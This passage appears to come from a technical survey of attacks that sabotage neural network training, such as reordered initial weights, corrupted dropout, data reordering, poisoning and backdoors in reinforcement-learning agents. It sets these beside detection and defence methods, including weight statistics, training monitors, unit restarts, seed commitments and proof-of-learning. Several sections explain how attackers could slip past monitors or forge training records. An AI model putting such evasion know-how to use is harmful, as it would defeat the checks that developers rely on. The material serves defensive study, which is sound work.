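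The neuron separation attack on CIFAR-100 would stand out in such a comparison, but only in the precision for apples, since recall improved. A developer would therefore have to check both precision and recall for all hundred classes, which makes 200 numbers, each based on about a hundred images. Sampling error alone is around 4 points for a class with 80% recall, so a few of the 200 will be off by 10 points in any run without an attack. If an attacker settled for a 10-point drop, it would be hard to tell from noise. Yuan and colleagues showed that an attacker can adjust the attack's strength this way, since precision starts to fall well before overall accuracy does.

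### Why row means matter

Grosse and colleagues describe the statistics of their reordered weights as inconspicuous. This is true of the mean and variance of the whole matrix, but not of the row means. Their digit network has 784 inputs and 392 units in its first layer, and He initialization draws the weights with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of about 0.05. The mean of one unit's 784 weights should then be close to zero, with a standard error of

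σ / √784 = σ / 28, or about 0.0018

After the full attack, the weights of an upper unit average −0.80σ, or about −0.040. Measured in standard errors, this is

−0.80σ ÷ (σ / 28) ≈ −22

In an untampered layer of this size, the most extreme row is usually about 3 standard errors from zero. An alarm set at 5 standard errors would go off by mistake in about one such layer in 4,500.

This test also detects the softer versions of the attack. The shift attack slides whole rows or columns, so their means stay the same. The soft knockout with r = 0.2 is even easier to spot, because it puts the most negative fifth of the weights together in rows that average −1.40σ, 39 standard errors below zero.

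The second matrix needs a test on its columns instead. Each row contains a positive half and a negative half, which cancel, so a test on the rows would find nothing wrong. Each column has 49 weights that average about +0.80σ or −0.80σ, with a standard error of σ/7, so the column means lie about 5.6 standard errors from zero.

Checking the largest singular value detects both cases. For a random matrix with 392 rows and 784 columns, this value should be about (√392 + √784) · σ, or 48σ. In the reordered matrix, the two blocks raise it to at least 0.80σ · √(392 × 784), or about 440σ, roughly nine times the expected value. In the second matrix, it is about four times the expected value. The same check would also detect SpecDef, which works by enlarging singular values.

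These tests need no training data and take a fraction of a second, but the developer has to run them before training starts, because training changes the row means. They are also weaker for small layers. In the credit network, which has 14 inputs, the mean of an attacked row is only 3 standard errors from zero, so the developer needs several such rows for convincing evidence.

An attacker who expects a row test could spread the negative weights more thinly. The attacker would have to keep the average weight in the upper rows at or above −0.11σ for every row of the digit network to stay within 3 standard errors. Many units would then switch on for some images. Nobody appears to have tested how much damage such an attack could still do, or to have tried the row test as a defence.

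### Dead units and small gradients in healthy networks

Counting dead units is the most direct check for this kind of attack, but a small sample can't show that a unit is off for every image. If a unit switches on for 1% of images, a batch of 128 will include none of those images about 28% of the time (0.99^128), and the unit will look dead. A full pass through the training set avoids this error and takes seconds for a small network.

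Networks that have not been attacked also contain units that do nothing useful. Evci trained a small network on MNIST and removed the smallest weights in stages until 90% were gone. This removed every weight from two of the eight filters in the first layer, and the loss still recovered.

Small gradients are just as ambiguous, because they are normal late in training. This helps to hide attacks such as the canary gradient of Pasquini and colleagues. But a gradient of exactly zero throughout a layer while the loss is high is a clear sign of trouble.

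Evci also found that the size of a unit's weights or gradient is a poor guide to whether the unit matters. Some units received very little gradient but still contributed to the prediction, and some that contributed almost nothing had large weights. A better measure compares each output of a unit with its average output:

saliency = |(average output − output) · gradient of the loss with respect to the output|

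This measure estimates how much the loss would change if a constant replaced the unit's output, and the software can calculate it for every unit during an ordinary backward pass. In Evci's experiments, the estimate tracked the true change well, with a few exceptions. The measure can find useless units more reliably, but it can't show why they are useless.

Accidents are probably far more common than attacks, so even an accurate alarm is hard to interpret. In *AUTOTRAINER*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained the same 34-layer network on MNIST a hundred times without any attacker. Most of the network died in 80 of the runs, and training accuracy in those runs averaged 11.35%, compared with 85.34% in the other 20. The runs differed only in random factors, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

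If dead layers occurred by accident in one run in 20 and through sabotage in one run in 1,000, a monitor that detected dead layers perfectly would still flag about 50 accidents for every attack. Repeating the run with a new random seed can help to distinguish them, because an accident of initialization should often disappear, while a doctored library would damage every run on that machine.

### Patterns in the order of the data

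If the training software shuffles the data properly, the loss of one batch is almost no help in predicting the loss of the next, apart from the general downward trend. Sorting the examples by difficulty stops easy and hard ones from averaging out within a batch, so the batch losses should swing visibly within each epoch.

Reordering whole batches is harder to detect, because each batch is still an ordinary random sample. Only their order is unusual, for example when the loss climbs steadily through every epoch. Many developers plot a smoothed loss curve or one value per epoch, which would hide both patterns.

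A short sequence, such as the 100 images that Li and colleagues placed at the start of training, leaves almost no evidence. The only reliable check is to compare each example used in training with the one that the declared random seed should have put in that position.

### Automatic monitors

Software engineers have built tools that monitor training runs and report common faults. AUTOTRAINER checks for five, including vanishing gradients and dying ReLU. It reports dying ReLU when at least 70% of the units have zero gradient and accuracy is still low. It reports a vanishing gradient when the gradient near the input is below 0.0001 and no more than a thousandth of the gradient at the output. *DREAM* (2024), a tool for repairing automated model searches, uses the same 70% and one-thousandth limits.

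Zhang and colleagues tested AUTOTRAINER on 495 models, of which 262 had known faults. It found all 316 faults in those models, including 24 cases of dying ReLU and 48 of vanishing gradients. It raised no false alarms on the 233 healthy models, though a sample that small can't rule out a false alarm rate of about 1%. Checking added about 1% to the training time of healthy models.

AUTOTRAINER did much worse on faults from outside its own collection. In *DeepDiagnosis*, Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues (2021) compared it with their own monitor and two others, DeepLocalize and UMLAUT, on 53 faulty programs, mostly from Stack Overflow and GitHub, and 203 faulty models from AUTOTRAINER's collection.

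| Tool | Faults noticed in 53 programs | Faults noticed in 203 models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDiagnosis | 46 | 138 |
| DeepLocalize | 45 | 191 |
| UMLAUT | 26 | 72 |
| AUTOTRAINER | 24 | Not retested |

*DeepFD* (2022) describes Amazon's SageMaker Debugger, a commercial product, as a set of built-in heuristics for finding faults during training. It is therefore similar to these tools, but this comparison did not include it.

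All the faults in these tests were ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate attacks, but the tools' published rules give some idea of what they would detect. Grosse and colleagues say that a shift of k leaves k active units, so with k = 4 about 99% of the 441 hidden units in their digit network would be silent. This is far above the 70% limit, so both AUTOTRAINER and DeepDiagnosis would probably raise an alarm. The attack may therefore be much easier to notice than its inventors suggest, if the victim uses such a tool.

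The subtler attacks would mostly go undetected. AUTOTRAINER would not flag Li and colleagues' ordered images, because accuracy stayed at about 95%. Neuron separation would probably escape detection too, because it silences only a tenth of one layer. An attacker who knows the limit on dead units could also avoid detection by keeping their share at 60%, though a network with that many dead units may still learn well.

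DeepDiagnosis has one check that could catch an attack that leaves gradients normal. The check reports weights that stop changing over five steps, as happens when a corrupted value permanently stalls the Adam optimizer.

Newer research on large training runs is mainly about detecting the opposite problem, a sudden explosion of the loss. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* that the usual measures, such as the size of the weights or gradients, give late and ambiguous warnings. Normal values differ between models and even between layers, and a rising value can simply mean that the network is learning.

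An alternative method compares each input to a layer with the direction that the layer's weight matrix stretches most. In a healthy layer, some inputs point along this direction and others against it. When nearly all of them point the same way, the layer responds to different inputs in much the same way, and its weights are likely to grow out of control. In a 12-layer GPT-2 model, this warning sign was visible by about step 6,600. The largest singular value of the affected weights began to look abnormal around step 8,000, and the loss exploded around step 11,000.

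Qiu and colleagues induced these failures with low-precision arithmetic and a high learning rate, and didn't test a deliberate attack. Their signal might also react to reordered weights. Reordering makes the first matrix stretch inputs most along a direction in which all pixels have the same sign, so every image without negative pixels would point the same way from the first step. But ordinary images already have a lot in common, so an untampered first layer could look lopsided too.

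### From noticing a fault to finding its cause

A monitor that detects a fault may still misdiagnose it. DeepDiagnosis detected 46 of the 53 faulty programs, but it identified the right symptom in only 37 and suggested a correct fix in only 28. It could not give the right advice for two programs with dropout rates that were too high.

Reordered weights would probably also cause Wardat and colleagues' tool to give the wrong diagnosis. When the tool finds too many inactive units, it checks the range of the data, the variance of the initial weights and the learning rate. The reordered weights would pass the variance check, which accepts anything between 0.00001 and 10. To check the learning rate, the tool divides the size of the gradient by the size of the weights and treats a result below 0.001 as a sign that the rate is too low. In a dead layer the result is zero, so the tool would report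 that the learning rate is too low.

AUTOTRAINER also changes the network or its settings until the symptom disappears. This helps someone who only wants a working model, but it could remove the effects of sabotage without anyone investigating them.

Asking for help online may not do much to reveal an attack. In late 2019 and early 2020, Grosse and colleagues searched the question-and-answer sites Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange and found 115 questions about networks that did badly on both training and test data. People who answered blamed a bug in 32.2% of the cases, the data in 31.3% and the design of the model in 30.4%. Only four questions received advice that could have exposed the attack. Three of those described networks that weren't learning at all or whose loss was diverging, so only one matched the attack's symptoms.

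The advice in that case was to run a gradient check, which compares the gradient from backpropagation with one measured directly by changing a weight slightly in both directions and recording how much the loss changes. For a weight in a dead layer, both methods give zero, so the check passes. The developer would find the problem only by noticing the zeros.

The study is a little more encouraging than its totals suggest, because one of the four answers recommended looking for layers whose activations are all zero, which would expose a dead layer immediately. That answer was rated 167, while the other three were rated 0 or 1, so many readers had probably seen it. Grosse and colleagues started with 332 posts and excluded 210, which leaves 122, but their categories add up to 159. This minor inconsistency hardly affects the conclusion that few people would think of the initial weights. However,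 the searches are now about seven years old, and nobody appears to have repeated them.

### Proving that someone did it on purpose

Even a developer who finds the cause may be unable to prove intent. Yuan and colleagues consider this an advantage of attacking dropout, because the attacker can blame any pattern in the dropped units on chance. Cloud providers promise nothing about how they make random choices, and the researchers argue that recording which units each step dropped would take too many resources.

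Records of which units were dropped would show that the choices were not random. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the chance that a particular unit is dropped for 100 images in a row is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30. The neuron separation attack keeps a tenth of the layer's units dropped for thousands of consecutive images. A developer could find the other attacks by comparing the dropped units with the activations or the labels, since ordinary dropout is unrelated to both.

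Records for one layer needn't take much storage. One bit per unit is enough, so a layer of 512 units would need about 35 megabytes for all 12 epochs of the CIFAR-10 experiment. Large models would need far more, but recording a random sample of steps would still reveal a persistent pattern.

Such a test can rule out chance but not a mistake, since a faulty random number generator might also drop the same units repeatedly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is even harder to tell an attack from a bug or poor training data by testing the finished model.

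Reordered weights are better evidence of intent if the victim saved a copy of them before training. The probability of such an arrangement arising by chance is negligible, and it is hard to think of a bug that would accidentally sort one matrix by rows and the next by columns. To identify the attacker, the victim would still need evidence from outside the training run, such as the altered library code and a record of who installed it.

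## Network designs and repairs that keep units trainable

Designers can guard against dead units by choosing an activation function whose slope is never zero, adding layers that recentre the pre-activations, or giving gradients a path around each layer. The training program can also detect and restart dead units. Nearly all the evidence for these measures comes from units that died by accident rather than from tests against an attacker.

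### Activation functions with a slope below zero

Leaky ReLU multiplies a negative pre-activation by a small number α, often 0.01, instead of replacing it with zero:

a = z if z is positive, and α · z otherwise

With leaky ReLU, both second-layer units in the small example of reordered weights would still have negative pre-activations, about −0.36 and −0.09, but each would pass back 1% of its gradient, so the network would learn slowly instead of not at all. The Adam optimizer, which Grosse and colleagues used in their main experiments, would offset much of the slowdown by rescaling the small gradients, so leaky ReLU would probably have weakened their attack considerably.

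Grosse and colleagues say that changing the activation function does not prevent vulnerability. Their attack on sigmoid networks supports this, but it relied on tiny weights, which shrink gradients under any activation function. Leaky ReLU also does little against a malicious federated server. It would let a faint gradient through the dead layer used by Pasquini and colleagues, but the server could set the final layer's weights to zero instead. Poisons that cancel the total gradient don't need dead units, and they worked on a network with leaky ReLU.

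Li and colleagues say that leaky ReLU and other activation functions remain untested against their ordering and poisoning attacks. If the loss of accuracy disappeared with leaky ReLU, that would be evidence that dead units caused it.

GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal random number is below z:

a = z · Φ(z)

slope = Φ(z) + z · φ(z)

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. The slope is about −0.083 at z = −1, −0.012 at z = −3 and −0.000007 at z = −5, so a unit slightly below zero can still learn, but one far below zero is effectively dead. In the reordered digit network, the second layer's pre-activations are around −176, where the slope is so small that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. GELU should therefore help against milder attacks but not against a full reordering. The same is true of Swish, a similar function that multiplies z by its logistic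 sigmoid.

### How much the activation function helps without an attacker

In continual learning, a network trains on a long series of changing tasks and gradually loses its ability to learn, so researchers have compared activation functions in this setting. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) found that leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 only slightly reduced the number of inactive units in game-playing agents. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested six activation functions, including leaky ReLU and Swish, on a slowly changing regression task, and the error eventually rose with all of them.

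A slope of 0.01 may be too small. Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, got the best results with slopes between about 0.6 and 0.9. Roughly 45% of the units were inactive when the slope was near zero. Few were inactive when it was near 1, but training became unstable. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a four-layer convolutional network trained either on all classes together or on groups of classes in turn.

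| Activation function | All classes together | Classes in turn |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 72.1% | 24.4% |
| Leaky ReLU | 72.0% | 28.6% |
| Leaky ReLU with a random slope | 73.7% | 33.0% |
| GELU | 72.5% | 20.9% |
| Swish | 73.2% | 24.4% |
| Sigmoid | 58.8% | 25.5% |

The low figures on the right probably also reflect forgetting of earlier classes, so they don't isolate the ability to learn. The left column shows that adding a leak as a precaution does almost no harm in ordinary training.

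In another test, which somewhat resembles sabotage, Lillo and Cheney multiplied all pre-activations by a factor between 0.25 and 2 for one epoch every ten epochs. They counted a unit as saturated when its absolute slope was below 0.001. Sigmoid and tanh networks failed to recover about half the time, and networks with leaky activation functions recovered far more often. This definition of saturation favours leaky ReLU, though, because a unit with a fixed slope of 0.01 or more can never count as saturated.

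Another approach is to let each unit learn its own slope. Razavi Rohani, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection*, add a linear term to any activation function f:

new output = f(z) + α · z · g(z)

The gate g is close to 1 where f is flat and 0 where f is steepest. With ReLU, this reduces to the older PReLU, a leaky ReLU with a trainable α. It kept networks learning on a series of random-label MNIST tasks, where plain ReLU, GELU and tanh all got worse.

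A trainable slope can also revive a unit that starts dead. Unit B from the opening example has a pre-activation of −1, an outgoing weight of 3 and an error of −2. If α starts at zero, its gradient is −2 × 3 × −1 = 6. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes α to −0.6, so B outputs 0.6 and its incoming weight gets a gradient. An attacker who controls the training code could prevent this by freezing α at zero.

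### Normalization layers

Batch normalization recentres each unit's pre-activations, so reordered weights should no longer kill a layer. Suppose a unit has pre-activations of −12, −10 and −8 on three examples. ReLU alone would turn all three into zero. After normalization they are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the unit is live on the third example. The scale γ and shift β normally start at 1 and 0, so they don't change this initially. A unit will be live on at least one example unless its pre-activation is the same for the whole batch.

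This works only if the normalization comes between the weights and the activation function. In many transformers, layer normalization comes before the weights, but this should also weaken the attack because it makes the inputs for each example add up to zero (again with γ at 1 and β at 0). The reordering gives a unit weights with a negative average, which adds the average times the sum of the inputs to the unit's weighted sum. That product is now zero.

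An attacker who can set batch normalization's scale γ and shift β can still kill the units. Pasquini and colleagues' server does this by setting both to zero. A very negative β also works, because no standardized value in a batch of N examples can exceed √(N − 1). For a batch of 128, this limit is about 11.3, so with γ at 1, a β of −12 switches the unit off for every example.

A library supplier would find this hard to hide, because γ and β, unlike ordinary weights, start at known constants. The victim only has to check that γ is 1 and β is 0, except in a few designs that start some γ at zero. A federated client can't make this check, because the server sends values that training has supposedly already changed.

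Normalization is also an unreliable remedy for accidental unit death. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 versions of MNIST, each with the pixels in a different order. A form of batch normalization that works on single examples left fewer dead units than plain training in the early tasks, but more in the later ones. Farias and Jozefiak got similarly inconsistent results with layer normalization. With plain gradient descent, it raised accuracy on random-label CIFAR-10 from 18% to 96%, but on random-label MNIST only from 11% to 14%.

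### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a block's input x to the result F(x) of the layers inside the block:

y = x + F(x)

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂y · (1 + F′(x))

If the block is dead, F′(x) is zero and the gradient reaches the earlier layers unchanged, so they can still train. The block's own weights will not update unless a change in its inputs makes the block active again.

An attacker who wants to stop all learning therefore has to kill every block and cut off the skip paths, some of which contain their own weights and normalization layers. If the attacker kills only the blocks, the network is left with little more than its first and last layers. It could still learn something, which might suit a saboteur, because poor accuracy attracts less attention than chance-level accuracy.

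Skip connections and normalization don't protect a network against attacks that leave its units active. Reshuffled training data, gradient-canceling poisons and unlearnable images all seriously damaged ResNet-18, which normally has both.

Accidental losses also occur in such networks. Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network with batch normalization on CIFAR-100, starting with five classes and adding five at a time while still training on all the earlier ones. With all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on the same data, and the number of units active less than 1% of the time had risen sharply.

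### Restarting inactive units

Sokar and colleagues find inactive units by comparing each one with the rest of its layer:

score = unit's average absolute output / average of this figure over the layer

If a layer's four units have average outputs of 2, 1.5, 0.46 and 0.04, the layer's average is 1, so each unit's score equals its average output. A unit is *dormant* when its score is at or below a threshold, usually 0.1 in their experiments, so only the last unit is dormant. The score measures output rather than gradient, so a leaky ReLU unit can be dormant and still able to learn.

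Their method, ReDo, checks the scores every 1,000 training steps on a batch of 64 examples. It redraws a dormant unit's incoming weights from the original random distribution and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The zeros prevent the restarted unit from disturbing the network's predictions. Only the outgoing weight v changes in the first step, because the gradient for the incoming weights has v as a factor. The incoming weights can learn from the second step.

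Sokar and colleagues tested ReDo on 17 Atari games with DQN, a standard game-playing algorithm. Training more often on the same game experience normally made DQN worse and left more units dormant. With ReDo, the agent could train four times as often and do about as well with a quarter of the experience. On simulated robots, where the networks were large for the task, ReDo did not improve performance.

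They also found that the problem depends on changing targets. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with fixed labels, the share of dormant units fell over time, but it rose when they shuffled the labels every 20 epochs. Most of the networks attacked in the earlier sections train on fixed labels, so these repairs come from a rather different setting.

Continual backpropagation, the method of Dohare and colleagues, restarts a few units at a steady rate instead of using a threshold. It keeps a running average of each unit's usefulness u:

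new u = 0.99 · old u + 0.01 · |output| · (sum of the absolute outgoing weights)

At each step, the program adds a small fraction of the number of mature units in the layer to a counter. When the counter passes 1, the program restarts the least useful mature unit in the same way as ReDo and subtracts 1 from the counter. New units are exempt until they reach a set age, because their outgoing weights start at zero and they would otherwise be restarted next. In a layer of 512 units with a fraction of 10^−5, this restarts about one unit every 200 steps.

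The main test in the preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) was a series of tasks that each required a network to tell two ImageNet classes apart. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear classifier. Continual backpropagation prevented the decline and also eliminated the 5% loss on CIFAR-100.

Farias and Jozefiak argue that a single reset threshold or rate is wrong for units that fire at different frequencies. Their self-normalized resets count the examples since a unit last fired, and reset the unit if so long a gap would be very unlikely given its history. If a unit usually fires on a fraction q of examples, the probability of n silent examples in a row is (1 − q)^n. With a probability threshold of one in a thousand, a unit that fires on half of all examples is reset after 10 silent ones,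 and a unit that fires on 1% is reset after 688.

The table shows their results with plain gradient descent, averaged over the last tenth of the tasks.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Random-label MNIST | Random-label CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 11% | 18% | 78% |
| Self-normalized resets | 85% | 97% | 99% | 89% |
| Continual backpropagation | 84% | 95% | 96% | 84% |
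| ReDo | 83% | 72% | 98% | 87% |
| L2 regularization | 82% | 80% | 95% | 83% |

Restarting units is not enough for transformers, because their attention layers have no such units to restart. On the scrambled Shakespeare tasks, a small language model ended with a loss of 3.01 without any countermeasure, 3.02 with self-normalized resets, and 0.31 with L2 regularization. Combining the resets with L2 regularization of only the attention weights lowered the loss to 0.09.

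### Would restarts undo an attack?

None of these experiments included an attacker who kills units on purpose, but the rules suggest what would happen. ReDo's score is undefined in a completely dead layer, because every output is zero and the score becomes 0/0. In standard floating-point arithmetic, comparing this result with the restart threshold returns false, so a program that follows the formula literally would never restart the layer. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator would fix this.

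Self-normalized resets have a similar gap, because a unit that was dead from the start has no past firing to compare with. The method would have to assume a firing rate for such units.

Continual backpropagation would work without changes, although slowly. The second hidden layer of the digit network that Grosse and colleagues attacked has 49 units, so with the settings from the CIFAR-100 experiment and batches of 64, the first restart there would come after a little over three epochs. If the restarted unit is live, gradients can reach the first layer again. The attack was meant to spoil 300 epochs of training, so the repair would take a small fraction of that time, provided the replacement weights don't come from the same doctored library.

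Restarts might also erase the private data that Feng and Tramèr's tampered models store in dead units, because ReDo would redraw the incoming weights that hold it. No one appears to have tried this.

Restarting dead units would not stop other attacks. A corrupted dropout routine would keep dropping the restarted units, and poisons that cancel the total gradient leave no dead units to find.

An attacker could badly damage training by reversing a single comparison in the restart code, so that it restarts the most active units instead of the dormant ones. Sokar and colleagues did this as a control, beginning with 10% of them every 1,000 steps and gradually reducing the share to zero. The agents' performance collapsed, and restarting random units had the same effect.

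### Backdoors in agents that stay trainable

Methods that help a network keep learning may also help it learn what an attacker wants. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents. A backdoored agent behaves normally until a trigger appears in its surroundings, then takes an action the attacker has chosen. The study combined seven methods for keeping agents trainable, including ReDo, layer normalization and weight clipping, with four existing attacks and 47 backdoor tasks.

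The methods made little difference when the attacker planted the backdoor during the original training. They mattered more when the attacker downloaded a finished agent, trained the backdoor into it and republished it. In that case, weight clipping, which keeps every weight within fixed limits, reduced the backdoor's success rate by 17% on average, but also reduced the agent's normal performance by 20%. ReDo helped only mildly. Ma and colleagues suggest that units used by the backdoor contribute little to the normal task, so ReDo sometimes restarts them by accident.

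Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) was the only one of the seven methods that strengthened the backdoor. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions in which small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. On simulated robots, SAM raised the backdoor's success rate from 17.8% to 32.6% and also improved normal performance. Three combinations of SAM with other methods raised the success rate to between 36.8% and 41.8%, even though some of the added methods weakened backdoors on their own.

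Their explanation is that a backdoor creates steep, narrow features in the loss. SAM amplifies the gradients from these features, then converges to weights where the backdoor survives further changes. The baseline success rate had a standard deviation of 15.7 percentage points between runs, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

The protective methods are also of limited use here, because the attacker runs the further training and could presumably turn off weight clipping or switch on SAM. SAM could also make the backdoor harder to find, since Ma and colleagues propose detecting backdoors by their unusually sharp loss, and SAM reduced that sharpness to about 2% of its former level.

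## Checking that training was run as specified

Restarts and sturdier network designs help only if the code that implements them has not been sabotaged. A developer who doubts the code, the data feed or the machines can check the training run against a specification fixed in advance. The specification contains the code, data, settings and random seed, the number from which the software computes all its "random" choices.

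### Genuine software and fresh weights

Attackers have already reached PyTorch through its supply chain. According to the PyTorch team, people who installed a nightly (test) build for Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 could have received a malicious package called torchtriton. PyTorch depended on a genuine package of that name, but the attacker uploaded a malicious one to the public index PyPI, and the installer downloaded that instead. The malicious package sent private files, including login keys, to an outside server. There is no sign that it altered any training, but code installed this way could have replaced the routine that draws initial weights. Yuan and colleagues cite the incident to show that a corrupted dropout routine could arrive the same way.

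A list of cryptographic hashes covering every dependency would have exposed the impostor package. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the file, so an installer can reject any package whose hash is not on the developer's list. A signature on PyTorch alone would not have been enough, because PyTorch itself was genuine.

Tools such as in-toto and Sigstore sign software and record how it was built. Prabhu and colleagues note that these tools protect against outside modification but not against insecure or malicious code from a library's own developers. A signed checkpoint has the same limitation, since the signature shows who saved the weights but not whether they are good.

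Reordered initial weights are easier to fix. The victim can draw new weights in a fraction of a second with a few lines of code that don't use the suspect library. Randomly shuffling the entries of each matrix, also without that library, would work too, because the attack changes only their positions.

Prabhu and colleagues built a more general defence called RNGGuard, which searches a library's source code for functions that use random numbers and replaces insecure ones at runtime. It can also test whether the numbers follow the right distribution, but it then runs much more slowly. That test would probably miss reordered weights, because they have exactly the right distribution.

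### Committing to a seed

Publishing the seed before training would let anyone regenerate the initial weights and the data order, but it would also help attackers. Li and colleagues' ordering attack, for example, needs the victim's initial weights. The trainer can instead publish a hash and reveal what went into it after the run:

commitment = hash(seed, salt, code, settings, data)

The salt is a long random number that prevents others from guessing a short seed by hashing every possible value. Prabhu and colleagues found that the TensorFlow version of Keras, a popular programming interface, picks its default seed from only a billion values, which an ordinary computer can hash quickly. Another version of Keras used the fixed text "global_seed" by default.

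A commitment doesn't stop a dishonest trainer from trying many seeds first and committing to a bad one. For a ten-layer network with ten units per layer, fewer than 1% of seeds give a network that is dead from the start, so finding one might take a few hundred tries. The same search would almost certainly fail for the reordered digit network, because a 64-bit seed has only about 2 × 10^19 possible values, far too few to expect that any of them would produce the required arrangement.

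Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, derive the seed from the dataset, so the trainer can't choose it freely. A trainer could presumably still make trivial changes to the data until a useful seed came up. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) has the protocol set the seed, which nobody can predict beforehand. Two parties can achieve the same with a joint seed:

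seed = hash(trainer's number, client's number)

The trainer first sends a hash of their number, the client then reveals theirs, and the trainer reveals last. Neither can steer the result.

The seed also fixes how the software should shuffle the data, so a verifier can regenerate the order and compare it with hashes of the batches. The training program has to hash each batch as it arrives, because the attacker described by Shumailov and colleagues sits between the stored data and the training program, and hashing the files on disk would not expose the attack. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers show where the randomness behind their batches came from, and Li and colleagues propose auditing the sample order, but neither team tested such a defence.

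### Random numbers with a proof attached

Yuan and colleagues suggest defending against dropout manipulation by generating the random numbers inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to alter. The environment signs each number, and the training software checks the signature before using the number.

Yuan and colleagues also suggest using a verifiable random function. The holder of a secret key turns an input, such as the step number and the layer, into a random-looking number and a proof. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this is the only valid number for that input, so the provider can't keep drawing numbers until the result drops the units it wants. They tested neither proposal.

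Both proposals protect the random numbers but not their use. A corrupted dropout routine could receive a correctly signed number and not use it. To catch this, someone has to recompute which units the number should have dropped, which amounts to rerunning part of the training.

Trusted hardware can protect the whole run instead of only the random numbers. This slows training, and a client loses all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one graphics processor, as Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) point out in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*.

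### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the trainer save the weights every k steps, along with the settings, the indices of the examples in each batch and hashes of the data. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next k steps and compares the result with the next saved set.

The comparison has to allow for small differences, because graphics processors add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. These differences accumulate over training. When the team repeated a whole CIFAR-10 run with the same initial weights and batches, the two final models were about 96% as far apart as two independently trained ones. After a single step, the figure was 0.1%.

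Frequent checkpoints make checking more precise but take up storage. The team's runs lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps. Saving a ResNet-50 with about 23 million weights every 12 steps would produce 6,500 checkpoints, or roughly 600 gigabytes. Saving once per epoch takes no more storage than normal practice, but the verifier must then repeat a whole epoch to check one interval.

To save work, the verifier checks only the largest updates in each epoch, on the theory that forgeries contain unusually large jumps. This helps an attacker who blocks gradients, because blocked gradients produce small updates. The verifier's tolerance could also let a frozen model pass. Jia and colleagues suggest setting it to the average size of a few updates, so a model that stayed still when it should have moved by one update might fall within it.

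Reordered initial weights would also pass proof-of-learning. The verifier uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether each layer's weights follow the declared distribution. The test is sensitive enough to detect, on average, a single training step on ResNet-50. But it sorts the values before comparing them, so their positions in the matrix don't affect the result. Every later training step would also pass, because the trainer did follow the gradients, including those that were zero.

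*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* examines how a thief could forge a training record for a stolen model. It reviews an earlier forgery that is a form of gradient blocking. The forger invents a series of closely spaced checkpoints leading to the stolen weights, then alters the training images until their gradients almost vanish. When the verifier repeats the training between two checkpoints, the weights hardly move, so they end up close enough to the next checkpoint to pass.

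That forgery worked with 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%, but the researchers couldn't get it to work when they made both about ten times smaller. Their own forgeries need less computation and work across different settings. They note that a forger who knows the rule for selecting updates can control which ones the verifier checks. They conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep networks train.

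### How many steps to check

Choosing steps at random removes that weakness. If an attacker tampers with a fraction f of the steps and the verifier repeats m random ones, the chance of detection is about

1 − (1 − f)^m

If the attacker tampers with 1% of the steps, 300 checks detect it with 95% probability. A dropout routine that misbehaves at every step would fail the first check.

Brief tampering is much harder to catch. In a run of 78,000 steps, 300 checks have only a 0.4% chance of including one particular step. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for spot-checking scientific training runs, would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of catching a single altered segment on its test models, which had at most 500,000 parameters. The trainer must also commit to the whole run before learning which segments the verifier will check, or they can cheat after the last checked segment without being caught.

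Some attacks need only a single step, because one corrupted gradient can permanently stall the Adam optimizer. A check that starts from an optimizer state saved after that step would reproduce the stall without revealing anything wrong. An attack that uses an ordered sequence of 100 images at the start of training also takes only a few steps. A verifier can cover that case by always checking the first batches in addition to a random sample.

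### Getting identical results on different machines

Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance. Their trainer calculates in higher precision than the model needs and rounds after each layer, which usually erases the differences between machines. Rounding fails to do this when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer gets 0.12499 and the auditor gets 0.12501, rounding to two decimals gives 0.12 and 0.13, and the two runs diverge from then on.

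The trainer therefore logs "down" for this number, and the auditor rounds down too. The trainer logs a direction only for numbers near a rounding boundary and marks the rest "ignore", because logging a direction for every number would create new mismatches. For example, if the trainer has 0.11999 and the auditor has 0.12001, both round to 0.12 without any instruction, but an instruction to round up would make the auditor round to 0.13.

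When training is exactly reproducible, the auditor can compare hashes instead of saved weights. The trainer arranges the hashes of all checkpoints in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs until a single root hash remains. If the auditor's rerun produces the same root hash, the runs were identical. If not, the two parties work down the tree to the first checkpoint where they differ, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then needs to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

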